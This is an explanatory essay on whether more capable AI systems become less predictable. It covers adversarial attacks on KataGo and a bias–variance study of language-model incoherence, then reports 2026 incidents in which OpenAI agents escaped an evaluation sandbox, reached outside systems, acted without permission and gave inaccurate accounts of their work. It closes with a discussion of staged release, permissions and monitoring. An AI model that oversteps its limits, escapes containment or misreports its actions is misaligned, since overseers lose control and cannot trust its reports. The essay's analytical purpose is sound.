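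KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on a forum version of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare when the program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them. There are also a huge number of kinds, which differ in size, contents and surroundings, and an adversary only needs to find one that the program misjudges. Driverless cars face a similar variety of unusual situations, but here someone is deliberately looking for the one the program handles worst.

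Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by exploiting a rule against repeating positions, which almost never affects a normal game. More search fixed this weakness more easily than the one involving rings.

Later versions of KataGo may do better, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, the forecast that a superhuman player will win was right for almost every opponent but failed badly when the opponent was trained to defeat that player. Claudius faced a similar test from customers who talked it into discounts. Being more capable doesn't by itself protect a system from people who look for its weaknesses.

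### Whether mistakes become more random

Competence should make an agent's actions easier to predict when there is only one right thing to do, as with a pupil who has mastered long division. There are usually many ways to get something wrong, so the range of likely actions narrows as mistakes disappear. When many actions are equally good, as in choosing a chess opening, the range stays wide even for a competent agent.

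AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein takes the opposite view. His 2023 "hot mess" hypothesis holds that as agents become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent, meaning that a single goal describes it less well. In a small survey, he had one group of people rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, while a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. This is weak evidence because both rankings were matters of opinion. People also know much more about what a famous person or a company does than about what an ant does, so they have more chances to notice inconsistencies.

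Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that includes Sohl-Dickstein among its authors, tested the idea by giving language models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

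For programming tasks, they checked the model's code with a series of small tests, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the code passes one such test in a fraction p of attempts. The average score is then p, which falls short of a perfect 1 by 1 − p, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p.

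| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model can become more incoherent by this measure while becoming easier to predict, as happens when it improves from 50 to 90 per cent on a single test. Someone who predicts a pass every time would be wrong in half the attempts before the improvement and a tenth afterwards.

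Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all since superseded. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave in risky situations. In every setting, incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks usually take longer, so difficulty alone might explain why longer attempts are more incoherent. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and each software task into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly more incoherent. Since the total error was similar, the larger share of variance means that the longer attempts differed more from one another. This is good evidence that a model's actions are harder to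 predict during long stretches of work.

The evidence about capability is mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The larger models also made fewer errors overall, so the greater incoherence of their errors on hard questions doesn't show that the models were harder to predict.

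In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Combining several attempts reduces the randomness. When o4-mini's answers to the same question were averaged, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers, so averaging 16 left about a sixteenth of it. But this doesn't work for actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, which an agent can't repeat and average.

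Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at a complex task, the failure is more likely to resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the goals in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they expect consistent errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. GenProg's empty lists are an example of such an error.

If an AI system's failures are random, nobody can predict which attempt will go wrong, but repeating the task will show how often failures occur. A consistent failure, such as KataGo's mistakes with ring-shaped groups of stones, may surprise everyone the first time and then be easy to predict.

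### Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

OpenAI's agents provided some real examples in 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes agents that escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training and had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

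OpenAI relied on the agents staying within the limits it had set. In effect, it was predicting that they would, and it was wrong both times.

The incidents are only weak evidence that more capable agents are less predictable. They made the news because they went wrong, and developers tend to give newer agents more tools and longer tasks, so the agents' surroundings changed along with their abilities. A comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute is more informative. According to Mint, it found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This shows that the newer model overstepped its limits more often, but not that people were worse at predicting it.

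OpenAI found similar problems in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved the release it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

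GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep a model within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles, Digital Trends reports. This fits Arbital's view of acts and outcomes. When a model is more persistent, it is easier to predict that it will finish a job but harder to predict how, and OpenAI's worry in this case was about how the model would do the job.

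The tests were useful because they gave OpenAI a reason not to release the model. But nobody can check how accurate the tests were, because the public never used the model.

### Choosing safeguards without predicting every act

Developers and regulators have to make decisions about more capable AI systems even though they can't predict each individual action. They can forecast how often certain kinds of behavior will occur, restrict the settings a system operates in, release it in stages, or enforce limits that hold whatever it does.

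Forecasting a failure rate requires a large record of past cases, a way to detect failures, and future cases similar to the recorded ones. OpenAI's deployment simulation had all three to some extent. With a much more capable model, future cases will be less like the recorded ones, because people will give it tasks they never gave its predecessor.

Restricting a system's environment requires controlling where it operates and accepting that it will be less useful, as when California took Waymo's taxis off its freeways. This approach works best for simple systems. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) points out that people can fully verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses by checking its code. For a superintelligence, he reports general agreement that restricting its environment is at best a temporary measure.

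A staged release limits how much harm a wrong forecast can do. Suppose a system completes n tasks in one stage without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many tasks, the developer should therefore be prepared for up to

k × n × 3/n = 3k failures.

Making each stage ten times larger than the last risks about 30 failures per stage, while doubling the size each time risks about six. Doubling is slower, though, because going from 1,000 tasks to a billion takes about twenty doublings, compared with six tenfold stages.

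This calculation assumes that later users resemble the early ones, that failures are found before the next stage begins, and that the developer can withdraw the system. People looking for weaknesses may not try a system until it is widely available. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone published the attack on it.

People can enforce limits on a system without predicting what it will do. Examples include halts in share trading and permissions that let a program read a file but not change it. GenProg could not have deleted the file of correct answers if its users had set such a permission. People still have to know what needs protecting and put the limit where the system can't alter it.

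Engineers who rely on a barrier still have to predict whether it will hold. That is usually easier than predicting the model's behavior, because they can understand a file permission better than a language model. However, a more capable agent is better at finding gaps, so a barrier that held against one model may not hold against the next. The agent that OpenAI was training in September got through a gap in the barrier around it. A separate system that monitored for such breaches raised an alert 15 minutes later, even though nobody had predicted how the agent would get out.
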